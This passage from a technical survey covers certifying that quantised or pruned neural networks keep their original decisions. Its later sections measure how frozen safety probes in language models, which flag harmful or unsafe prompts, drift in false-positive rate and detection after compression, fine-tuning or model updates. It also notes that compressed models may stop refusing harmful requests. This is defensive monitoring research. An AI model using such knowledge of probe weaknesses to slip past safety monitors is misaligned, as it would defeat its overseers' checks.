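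| Share pruned | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Worst-case radius | Hoeffding, 99.99% | Bernstein, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing one point in 10,000 to fail increases the radius by only 9% to 20% over the worst-case method. The rows do not isolate the effect of heavier pruning, because the tolerance also rises.

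The certificate limits how much the output changes, so a guarantee about decisions needs another step. With ten classes, one could bound the change in the chosen class's lead over each of the other nine. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.01%, all nine hold with probability at least 99.91%. Where all nine hold, the decision survives if each original lead exceeds the bound on its change.

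Uniform noise around an input also differs from the distribution of inputs a deployed classifier receives. SimCert assumes that the varied pixels change independently, but a change in lighting moves them together. Suppose 15 pixels have equal weights in the linear bound and each can move by up to $r$. If they all move by $r$ in the same direction, the result is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean under independent noise. Such a change is almost impossible under SimCert's assumption, but it may happen every evening in images from a real camera. The allowed 0.01% of the volume could therefore contain many of the images users send.

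### Testing a sample of inputs

A developer who can draw inputs from the deployment distribution can estimate the disagreement rate directly by running both networks. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no disagreements in 3,000 inputs therefore bounds the disagreement rate at about 0.1%. A bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 inputs with no disagreements. The method still works if there are a few disagreements, but the bound is higher. For example, three in 3,000 give an observed rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.26%.

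The calculation uses only the networks' decisions, so it works for a transformer as well as a small ReLU network, and it accounts for rounding on the actual hardware. A developer can also apply it to SimCert's setting by drawing points uniformly from the region. SimCert's advantage is that its probability is a proven bound with no sampling error, while the sampling method has a 5% chance of producing a limit below the true rate.

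The inputs must be independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames of one video provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate images. The developer must also not have used them to choose the compressed network. If the developer tests 20 versions on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one with no disagreements, a simple correction for the 20 attempts raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. Suppose the networks always disagree on one rare kind of input, which makes up 0.1% of the test distribution. A sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no such inputs. If they later make up 10% of the traffic, one decision in ten will change, and the original test result will not show it. CoMPAQt's bound still holds after such a shift, because it covers every input in the stated range.

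## Input perturbations and compression under one guarantee

A developer may already have a certificate that the reference network is robust to input perturbations. The certificate also holds for the compressed network if the two networks make the same decision on every input in the certified region, so the guarantee has to cover simultaneous changes to the input and the network.

### Robustness is not inherited

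Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that quantisation can destroy robustness or create it, and that adding bits can do either. One output of their example network computes $\tfrac32(1 - x/2)$, one neuron at a time. After each step, the network drops whatever its fractional bits cannot hold. For $x = 1.5$:

| Fractional bits | $x/2$ | 1 minus the previous value | 3/2 times the previous value |
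|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (exact here) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score is lowest at 2 bits and higher with fewer or more bits. Giacobbe and colleagues add a second output that makes the 2-bit version the only one that can change its decision for inputs within 1 of 1.5, but the only robust one for inputs within 2 of 4.5.

They also tested a small MNIST classifier and its 6- to 10-bit versions, letting every pixel vary by one or two grey levels. A solver modelled the integer arithmetic exactly. These are the results for the 244 images on which every check finished:

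| Outcome | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both robust | 66.4% | 84.8% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Only the original robust | 25.0% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Only the quantised version robust | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Neither robust | 5.3% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

At 8 bits, about one in thirty of the original network's robustness results no longer holds. Many of the losses at 6 bits are probably ordinary errors on the unchanged image, because the 6-bit network's accuracy on these images was only 73.4%, compared with 94.7% for the original. But robustness also did not always increase with precision on real images, since some were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10.

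The same method applies to other properties. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, Giacobbe and colleagues computed the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. This difference rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error showed no such trend.

### A margin large enough for both changes

A sufficiently large margin does let the certificate carry over. Let $\rho$ be the input radius and $L_{ab}$ a margin Lipschitz constant for the reference network's lead of class $a$ over class $b$, valid within that radius. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which compression changes any logit at any input in the ball. For every input $\tilde x$ in the ball,

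$$m'_{ab}(\tilde x) \;\ge\; m_{ab}(\tilde x) - 2\Delta \;\ge\; m_{ab}(x) - L_{ab}\,\rho - 2\Delta .$$

The first step is the single-logit rule and the second is the Lipschitz bound. The compressed network therefore chooses class $a$ throughout the ball if

$$m_{ab}(x) > L_{ab}\,\rho + 2\Delta \quad\text{for every competitor } b.$$

With a margin of 3 and a constant of 4, the reference network has a certified radius of 3/4 = 0.75. If compression can change each logit by up to 0.3, the radius falls to (3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6. Murray's certificates for floating-point execution have the same structure but use a bound on rounding error instead of the compression term.

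A logit change measured only at $x$ cannot replace $\Delta$. Suppose that, at distance $t$ from $x$ in some direction, the reference logits are $1.5 - 2t$ and $-1.5 + 2t$, and the compressed logits are $1.5 - 2.5t$ and $-1.5 + 2.5t$. The networks agree at $t = 0$, so the measured change is zero, and using it in place of $\Delta$ would leave the certified radius at 0.75. But the compressed logits tie at $t = 0.6$, where each differs from its reference value by 0.3.

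Difference analyses such as ReluDiff and QEBVerif can supply the bound because they already cover a region of inputs. The layer-by-layer bound must use the largest activation norms anywhere in the ball instead of those measured at $x$.

For a frozen linear probe, the bounds on the activation shifts from input perturbation and compression add. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $K$ and compression shifts the activations by at most $r$ throughout the ball of radius $\rho$ around the input, the total shift is at most $K\rho + r$. The probe's decision survives if its original score is more than $\|w\|_2(K\rho + r)$ from the threshold.

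A developer can also certify the compressed network separately, using its own margin and Lipschitz constant. If both networks choose class $a$ at $x$ and both are robust within $\rho$, they agree throughout the ball. The combined condition is more useful when the compressed network rounds its activations and so has no Lipschitz constant, or when one bound on $\Delta$ covers several compressed versions.

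### Certificates for a set of weight changes

A guarantee can cover many compressed versions of a classifier by certifying every weight change up to a given size. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, look for the largest $\epsilon$ such that an input keeps its class as long as each weight changes by at most $\epsilon$.

If only one layer's weights change, each by at most $\epsilon$, the activations $v$ entering that layer stay the same, so the input to each of its neurons moves by at most $\epsilon\|v\|_1$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For each ReLU that might switch on or off, the method bounds the output between two straight lines and carries these bounds to the logits. It then searches for the largest $\epsilon$ at which the lower bound on the correct class's logit still exceeds the upper bound on every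 other class's logit.

Rounding to the nearest grid point falls inside the certified set if half the step is at most $\epsilon$ and no weight is clipped. Pruning falls inside it if no removed weight is larger than $\epsilon$. The table gives the certified sizes for the last four layers of a ten-layer MNIST classifier. The last column converts them into bit widths for weights between −1 and 1:

| Layer | Certified change per weight | Change made by an attack | Bits needed |
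|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 16 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 7 |

The attack alters weights so that chosen images receive the wrong class while others keep theirs. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. But from layer 10 to layer 7, the attack's size falls by less than half, while the certified size falls by a factor of about 4,000. Most of the drop in certified size therefore probably comes from bounds that loosen with each additional layer, as Weng and colleagues also acknowledge.

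Certifying changes to several layers requires intervals, because the activations entering later layers vary too. If an activation and its weight each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21. Starting from an interval for every pixel instead of a fixed image extends the certificate to input changes as well. The lower bound that Weng and colleagues print for this case is unsound because it adds an error term that should be subtracted. For a fixed activation of 1, a weight of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives 1.1 instead of 0.9.

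They also used the certified sizes to guide quantisation, limiting each layer's weight changes to the median certified size over 100 training images. This raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer classifier of house-number photographs by around 10%. However, the median is larger than some images' certified sizes, so the result is evidence for a better quantisation method but doesn't certify every image.

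### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* turns a classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in the input. The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor an analysis of the layers.

Suppose $f$ chooses class $a$ with probability $p$ under noise centred on $x$. Moving the centre by $\delta$ cannot reduce this probability below

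$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. As long as the probability stays above 1/2, $g$ keeps choosing $a$, so its decision is safe for every input change shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 1.28. The result comes from a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter and holds for any $f$, including networks that round their activations or use attention.

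However, the certificate applies to $g$, not to a single run of $f$. Certifying one input can take 100,000 runs of $f$, and even a prediction from $g$ without a certificate takes many, which uses up some of the computation that compression saves. The certifier estimates a lower bound on $p$ from these runs, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about $3.8\sigma$.

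Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, show how a certificate of this kind passes to a compressed network. If the two networks disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the noisy copies of $x$, the compressed network chooses $a$ with probability at least $p - \zeta$, and its smoothed version has radius

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.23 instead of 1.28. At a probability of 0.99, the radius falls by more, from 2.33 to 2.05. Measuring disagreement around the centre is enough here, unlike in the combined margin condition, because Cohen's theorem already accounts for moving the centre.

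For 8-bit quantisation, the average upper limit on disagreement was 0.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.6% for an ImageNet one. Small shares take fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a share to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the share is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. Ugare and colleagues reuse the original noise, so they only have to run the compressed network. For inputs whose $p$ is close to 1, where subtracting $\zeta$ weakens the guarantee considerably, they estimate the compressed network's probability directly.

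Their method took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91 to reach the same average radius on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The saving was smaller on ImageNet, where it took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8. Heavier pruning produced more disagreement, and for an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights removed, the method was as slow as starting again, or slower.

### Smoothing with integer arithmetic

Smoothing normally adds floating-point noise, which requires arithmetic that an integer-only processor cannot do. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) replace this noise with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes each value $h$ on the quantization grid with probability proportional to $\exp(-h^2/2\sigma^2)$. The radius formula keeps its form but uses the discrete distribution, and the certificate covers only input changes that lie on the grid. They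 report accuracy comparable to that of floating-point smoothing and speeds four to five times higher on ordinary processors and mobile devices.

For an image already on the grid, adding rounded Gaussian noise gives the same result as adding the noise and then rounding. Rounding can therefore count as part of $f$, and the original theorem holds for any $f$. Lin and colleagues argue instead that rounding ordinary Gaussian noise in advance would not give a rigorous guarantee, because the rounding error is hard to account for. Their own proof assumes that discrete noise has the same distribution in every direction, which is exactly true only of continuous Gaussian noise. The difference should be small when $\sigma$ spans many grid steps.

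### Noise on the activations

Smoothing can also protect a downstream classifier from activation shifts, by Cohen's theorem with the activations $u$ in place of the input. Let $H(u)$ be the class that the downstream classifier $h$ is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $u$. If $h$ chooses class $a$ with probability $p$ under this noise, then $H$ still chooses $a$ after any activation shift with Euclidean norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

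For a binary linear probe, this reproduces the earlier margin condition. Noise moves the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|s(u)-t|}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = \frac{|s(u)-t|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Smoothing therefore has no benefit for a linear probe. It is more useful when $h$ consists of several transformer layers, whose Lipschitz bounds are vacuous. The encoder runs once per input, and only $h$ runs repeatedly.

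The developer still needs a proven bound on the shift, and $h$ has to work on very noisy activations. For example, rounding 4,096 activations with a step of 0.01 can shift them by up to 0.32. Certifying that shift with $p = 0.9$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each activation. The noise vector then has a length of about 16, fifty times the shift. An existing classifier may well fail under so much noise, and if it is retrained, it is no longer a frozen probe.

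If the developer has also compressed $h$, the rule from Ugare and colleagues applies again, so the disagreement between the original and compressed versions of $h$ on noisy activations reduces $p$.

### Choosing bit widths by certified radius

*ARQ* (Yang, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) uses smoothing to choose the number of bits for each layer. It takes a limit on computation and a network trained with Gaussian noise. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes bit widths for the weights and activations of every layer, and ARQ quantises the network, retrains it briefly and estimates its average certified radius on 500 images. The agent's reward is the change in that average. The incremental method of Ugare and colleagues reduces the computation needed for these repeated estimates.

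With ResNet-50 on ImageNet and $\sigma = 1$, ARQ reached an average radius of 0.916 using 1.5% of the bit operations of the full-precision network, which reached 0.914. That difference is too small to show an improvement, but the best competing method reached 0.884. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, the average radius fell from 0.846 to 0.774. For ResNet-50 at $\sigma = 0.5$, search and evaluation took 105 hours with ARQ, compared with 57 and 76 hours for two other methods that search for bit widths.

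An average radius can stay the same while some images lose their certificates and others gain them. ARQ also retrains the network, so its certificates apply to the new classifier and do not guarantee that it agrees with the original.

### Training for compression and certification together

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, which prepares a network for compression by training it together with a compressed copy. The training penalises ordinary errors and failures to withstand input changes. For pruning, the copy loses a randomly chosen share of its weights, between 25% and 75%, in each training batch. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS searches for the most harmful change of at most 0.25 per weight. This range covers the quantised weights if the quantisation step is at most 0.5 and no weights are clipped. The search may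 still miss the worst change, so the certificates come from a separate verifier after training.

The table compares CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not consider compression. It gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that were correctly classified and certified when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range. Pruning removed the smallest weights in each layer.

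| Compression | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CACTUS trained for pruning) | 62.83% | 61.90% | 35.13% | 34.76% |
| 50% pruned | 58.08% | 63.16% | 34.52% | 34.74% |
| 70% pruned | 57.27% | 64.74% | 31.73% | 32.46% |
| None (CACTUS trained for quantisation) | 62.83% | 60.73% | 35.13% | 32.65% |
| 16-bit floating point | 31.25% | 58.27% | 12.11% | 31.89% |
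| 8-bit integers | 17.86% | 58.33% | 1.12% | 28.81% |

At the smaller radius, the pruned CACTUS networks have higher certified accuracy than the unpruned one. At 8/255 and 70% pruning, CACTUS leads SABR by only 0.73 points, less than the standard deviation across three training runs. An appendix gives a larger lead because it lists SABR's main-table result for 50% pruning as its unpruned result and shifts the 70% result the same way.

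The quantisation results need more caution. SABR's certified accuracy halves in 16-bit floating point, a surprisingly large loss for such mild rounding, so the baseline may have had another problem. QA-IBP, which trains specifically for 8-bit networks, is a fairer comparison. It reached 56.90% and 20.75% at the two radii, against 58.33% and 28.81% for CACTUS. Xu and Singh certify with α,β-CROWN but don't describe how they model integer rounding between layers, so their certificates may not cover a deployed network that rounds its activations.

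Training for one form of compression does not prepare a network for another. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network trained for pruning fell from 34.76% certified accuracy to 21.64% when stored in 8-bit integers. A network trained for both pruning and quantisation had 31.20% certified accuracy after 70% pruning and 27.51% at 8 bits. Training took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantisation, compared with 296 for SABR. The uncompressed networks lost up to about 2.5 points of certified accuracy.

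Certified accuracy also gives a limited guarantee of agreement. If two networks are both certified for the correct class on the same image, they agree throughout the ball around it. At 2/255, the CACTUS network certifies 60.73% of images before 8-bit quantisation and 58.33% afterwards, so both versions must be certified on at least 19% of images. The true overlap is probably much higher, but measuring it requires an image-by-image comparison.

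## Measured stability of frozen classifiers after compression

Developers can rarely prove that a large compressed network makes the same decisions as the original, so most evidence comes from running both networks on the same inputs. Researchers usually count the changed decisions for image classifiers, but for frozen probes in language models they more often measure how well the probe still separates two kinds of input, which does not show how many decisions changed.

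### Image classifiers with rounded weights

The 6-bit CIFAR-10 classifier from Kiseleva's largest experiment changed its decisions on 5.3% of the 10,000 test images, or about 530. Its accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, a net loss of about 29 correct answers.

Among the images close to a boundary, meaning the fifth with the smallest margins, 24.5% changed class. These changes were about nine-tenths of the total, and only about 0.5% of the other images changed class.

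With coarser rounding, the changes spread to images with larger margins. Kiseleva trained a smaller network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and rounded its weights to 6, 4 and 3 bits. The last column follows from the other two:

| Weight bits | All decisions changed | Changed in the lowest-margin fifth | Changed among other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 4.8% |
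| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 19% |

The margin condition predicts this pattern, because a larger change in the logits can overturn larger margins. Retraining the network for low precision does not necessarily preserve its decisions either. A version retrained with 4-bit weights and activations passed Kiseleva's accuracy-based selection but changed 16.7% of decisions.

Checking only test images can also miss changes elsewhere in the input space. Reducing a small digit classifier's weights to 8 bits changed none of its decisions on test images, but it changed 0.56% of its decisions on a grid of points covering a two-dimensional slice of the input space. At 4 bits, 0.22% of decisions changed on test images and 9.5% on the grid. Many of the grid points may not resemble real digits, but a certificate for a whole region would have to cover them.

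The CIFAR-10 results come from small networks. Kiseleva calls the network in the largest experiment compact but gives no parameter count, and its accuracy before rounding was only 70%. The 20-layer classifier that Elthakeb and colleagues quantised reached 92.6% on the same dataset. A weaker classifier may have more small margins, so a stronger one might change fewer decisions. Still, Rane's 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a much stronger network, changed 4.07% of decisions. Kiseleva also simulated the rounding in floating point and, in the weight-only tests, kept the activations at full precision, so the results don't include errors from integer hardware.

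### Frozen probes in quantised language models

Duan trained linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each probe classified prompts from the activations at the last token. The four tasks were to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, froze them and tested them on altered versions of the models.

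The main measure was the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
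|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit rounding with the bitsandbytes library | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.33% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

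*LoRA* fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. *QLoRA* does the same with a quantised model. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 16 of the 840 tests of quantisation alone (1.9%).

Duan suggests that quantisation does less damage than fine-tuning because it is meant to preserve what the network computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. Fine-tuning usually left the relevant information in the activations. In 42 tests, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the old probes had failed mostly because they used the wrong direction.

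Duan tested QLoRA with one adapter, trained on safety data, while the LoRA rows are averages over three adapters trained for different purposes. The type of fine-tuning could therefore account for some of the difference, so the QLoRA result does not show that quantisation makes fine-tuning more harmful.

The 840 tests also provide less evidence than 840 independent tests would. They come from only seven compressed models, because three of the five quantisation methods were available only for Qwen. All the probes tested on the same compressed model share its activation shift. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the rate of large drops, 1.18% to 3.07%, is therefore probably too narrow to predict how an eighth compressed model would behave.

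A partial replication in October 2026 found that one model was more sensitive. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B again and added the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, using probes that identify unsafe prompts. They compared standard probes with *anchored* ones, which replace each activation vector with its angles to a fixed set of example activations. The table gives the average change in AUROC, multiplied by 100:

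| Model and format | Standard probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 bits | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8 bits | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 bits | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The first two columns average over probes at six layers, and Bakker and Louizos report that the loss for standard probes on the 3B model was concentrated in one layer. If that layer accounted for the whole 3.6-point average loss, its loss would be about 22 points, a serious failure for a developer who had placed a probe there.

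Most of the improvement from anchored probes seems to come from combining layers, since anchoring a single layer helped little. After fine-tuning, standard probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points, while the six-layer anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. These results agree with Duan's finding that fine-tuning does more damage than quantisation.

If a reference activation vector of length $R$ shifts by at most $r < R$, its angle to any fixed anchor changes by at most $\arcsin(r/R)$. A shift of 5% of the vector's length therefore changes each angle by at most about 3 degrees. To certify a decision, the developer would still need a proven limit on $r$.

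### Why a stable AUROC can accompany changed decisions

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a probe's decision depends on whether its score crosses a threshold. For a linear probe with weights $w$, let $\bar\delta$ be the average activation shift over all inputs. The change in the score on input $x$ is

$$w\cdot\delta(x) = w\cdot\bar\delta + w\cdot\big(\delta(x)-\bar\delta\big).$$

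The first term is the same for every input, so it can move many scores across a fixed threshold but cannot change their order or the AUROC. The second term varies between inputs, so it can affect the order and the AUROC as well as which scores cross the threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a standard normal distribution, and its scores on harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. If compression adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.983, but the decisions change:

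| Change in every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |

In a service that handles a million benign prompts a day, the increase of 0.5 would raise false alarms from 10,000 to about 34,000.

AUROC can also fall without any decision changing. If harmful prompts that the probe already misses receive even lower scores, they rank below more of the benign prompts but stay on the same side of the threshold.

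A uniform shift shows up in the false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts flagged), but changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do in accuracy scores.

Duan's test sets were too small for precise measurements at a 1% threshold. Each contained at most about 150 negative examples, so 1% was one or two prompts.

### Frozen thresholds after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a frozen probe's false-positive rate changes when the model is replaced by a new version, rather than a compressed copy. One such update is the change from a base model to one trained to follow instructions. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old version, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one.

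Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. In the worst case, an update of Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Another Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 comparisons met either of Duan's criteria for a problem (an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70).

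Changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explain most of the movement in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested this by rescaling the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation, then applying the old threshold. The result matched the actual change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests. Adjusting only the mean achieved this in 73.0%, so a uniform shift like the one in the example is often only part of the change.

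A developer can use the same idea to check an update without new labels. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values after it, and $t$ the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of about

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((t-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((t-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

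In the example with an increase of 0.5, this factor is 3.4. Shire and Kim raised an alarm when the factor was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over 156 tests at different layers, this check detected 91.8% of the cases in which the true rate had at least doubled or halved, while the AUROC check detected 1.9%. The factor check raised no alarm in 89.8% of the other cases. Counting how many stored benign prompts the probe flagged on the new model worked about as well as the formula.

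These results probably overstate the effect of quantisation, because most of the new versions had received further training. At the other extreme, Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. The effect of quantisation may lie anywhere between these two. Duan's AUROC results don't narrow the range, because uniform shifts in the scores don't affect AUROC.

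*Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, provides more direct evidence on compression. Shire and Kim, who cite it, report that a frozen harm probe flags fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after 2:4 pruning, which removes two of every four weights, but they do not say how large the drop is. They also report that a compressed model may stop refusing harmful requests even when the probe's AUROC holds up. This is possible because the probe reads activations at one layer, while the refusal also depends on later layers, which compression changes too.

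### Resetting the threshold and realigning the activations

The simplest repair is to score a stored set of benign prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine of their comparisons. The false-positive rate, averaged over many random choices of prompts, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

A single reset is less precise. With 1,000 benign prompts, the new threshold is about the tenth-highest score. If the prompts are independent, the true false-positive rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of such resets. Resetting the threshold does not restore detection ability lost in the update. After the Mistral update that raised false positives to 15.12%, the probe with its reset threshold detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

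Another repair shifts the probe's inputs instead of its threshold. Many probes first subtract the average activation vector of their training data from each input. Replacing this vector with the compressed model's average on the same prompts removes the common term $w\cdot\bar\delta$. Shire and Kim report that this *re-centring* removed most of the drop in detection at the main layers in the pruning study.

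The prompts used for re-centring need a similar mix of harmful and benign examples to the probe's training prompts. When Shire and Kim recalculated the means and standard deviations from traffic that was 99% benign, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. Half of the training prompts had been harmful, so the average of mostly benign traffic differs from the training average even if the model has not changed.

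*Realignment* tries to undo more of the shift. The developer runs both networks on the same unlabelled prompts and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that $A\phi'(x)$ is close to $\phi(x)$. The frozen probe then reads $A\phi'(x)$. For a linear probe, this needs no extra computation at run time, because

$$w\cdot A\phi'(x) = (A^{\top}w)\cdot\phi'(x),$$

and the developer can store $A^{\top}w$ as the new weights.

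In Duan's tests after fine-tuning, realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that realignment restored the false-positive rate much less reliably. The rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted $A$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares, and in 13 of the 27 when they restricted $A$ to rotations and reflections. Even when activations match closely on average, the highest benign scores may not return to their old level, so a developer who realigns a probe should measure its false-positive rate again.

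After realignment, the margin condition applies to the remaining error $A\phi'(x)-\phi(x)$. Realignment could make more decisions certifiable if a developer could prove a small bound on this error for new prompts, but fitting $A$ closely on a sample does not prove such a bound.

### How the measurements compare with worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds for ordinary transformers grow with depth and exceed $10^{27}$ over twelve attention layers under the favourable assumptions used earlier. Duan found little loss of AUROC from quantisation at any depth tested, from layer 4 to layer 24. These results are compatible because the bound covers the worst possible shift at every layer, while Duan measured the effect of the shifts that actual quantisation methods produced on ordinary prompts. A vacuous bound therefore does not mean that a probe will fail. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's 8-bit bounds for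 small MNIST classifiers left a similar gap between guaranteed and actual agreement.

Average stability does not prove that any particular decision survives. A good result for one model also may not carry over to a smaller model of the same family, as the sensitive layer in Qwen2.5-3B shows.

Duan, Bakker and Louizos, and Shire and Kim report performance on samples of prompts and do not certify individual decisions. Duan says a tool for predicting which probes will degrade is useful for "triage, not certification". Applying the margin condition to new prompts requires a proven limit on the activation shift, and none of these measurements provides one.

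A developer can still obtain a statistical guarantee for the false-positive rate without analysing the transformer. Shire and Kim note that resetting the threshold on benign prompts drawn from the deployment population could provide one, although their own reset does not. With 1,000 independent prompts, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth keeps the true rate below 1% with about 97% confidence. The probe then flags about 0.5% of benign prompts on average, so it detects fewer harmful ones. Like the sampling limits on disagreement, the guarantee applies only while benign traffic resembles the sample, and it doesn't ensure that the probe's decisions match those made before compression.
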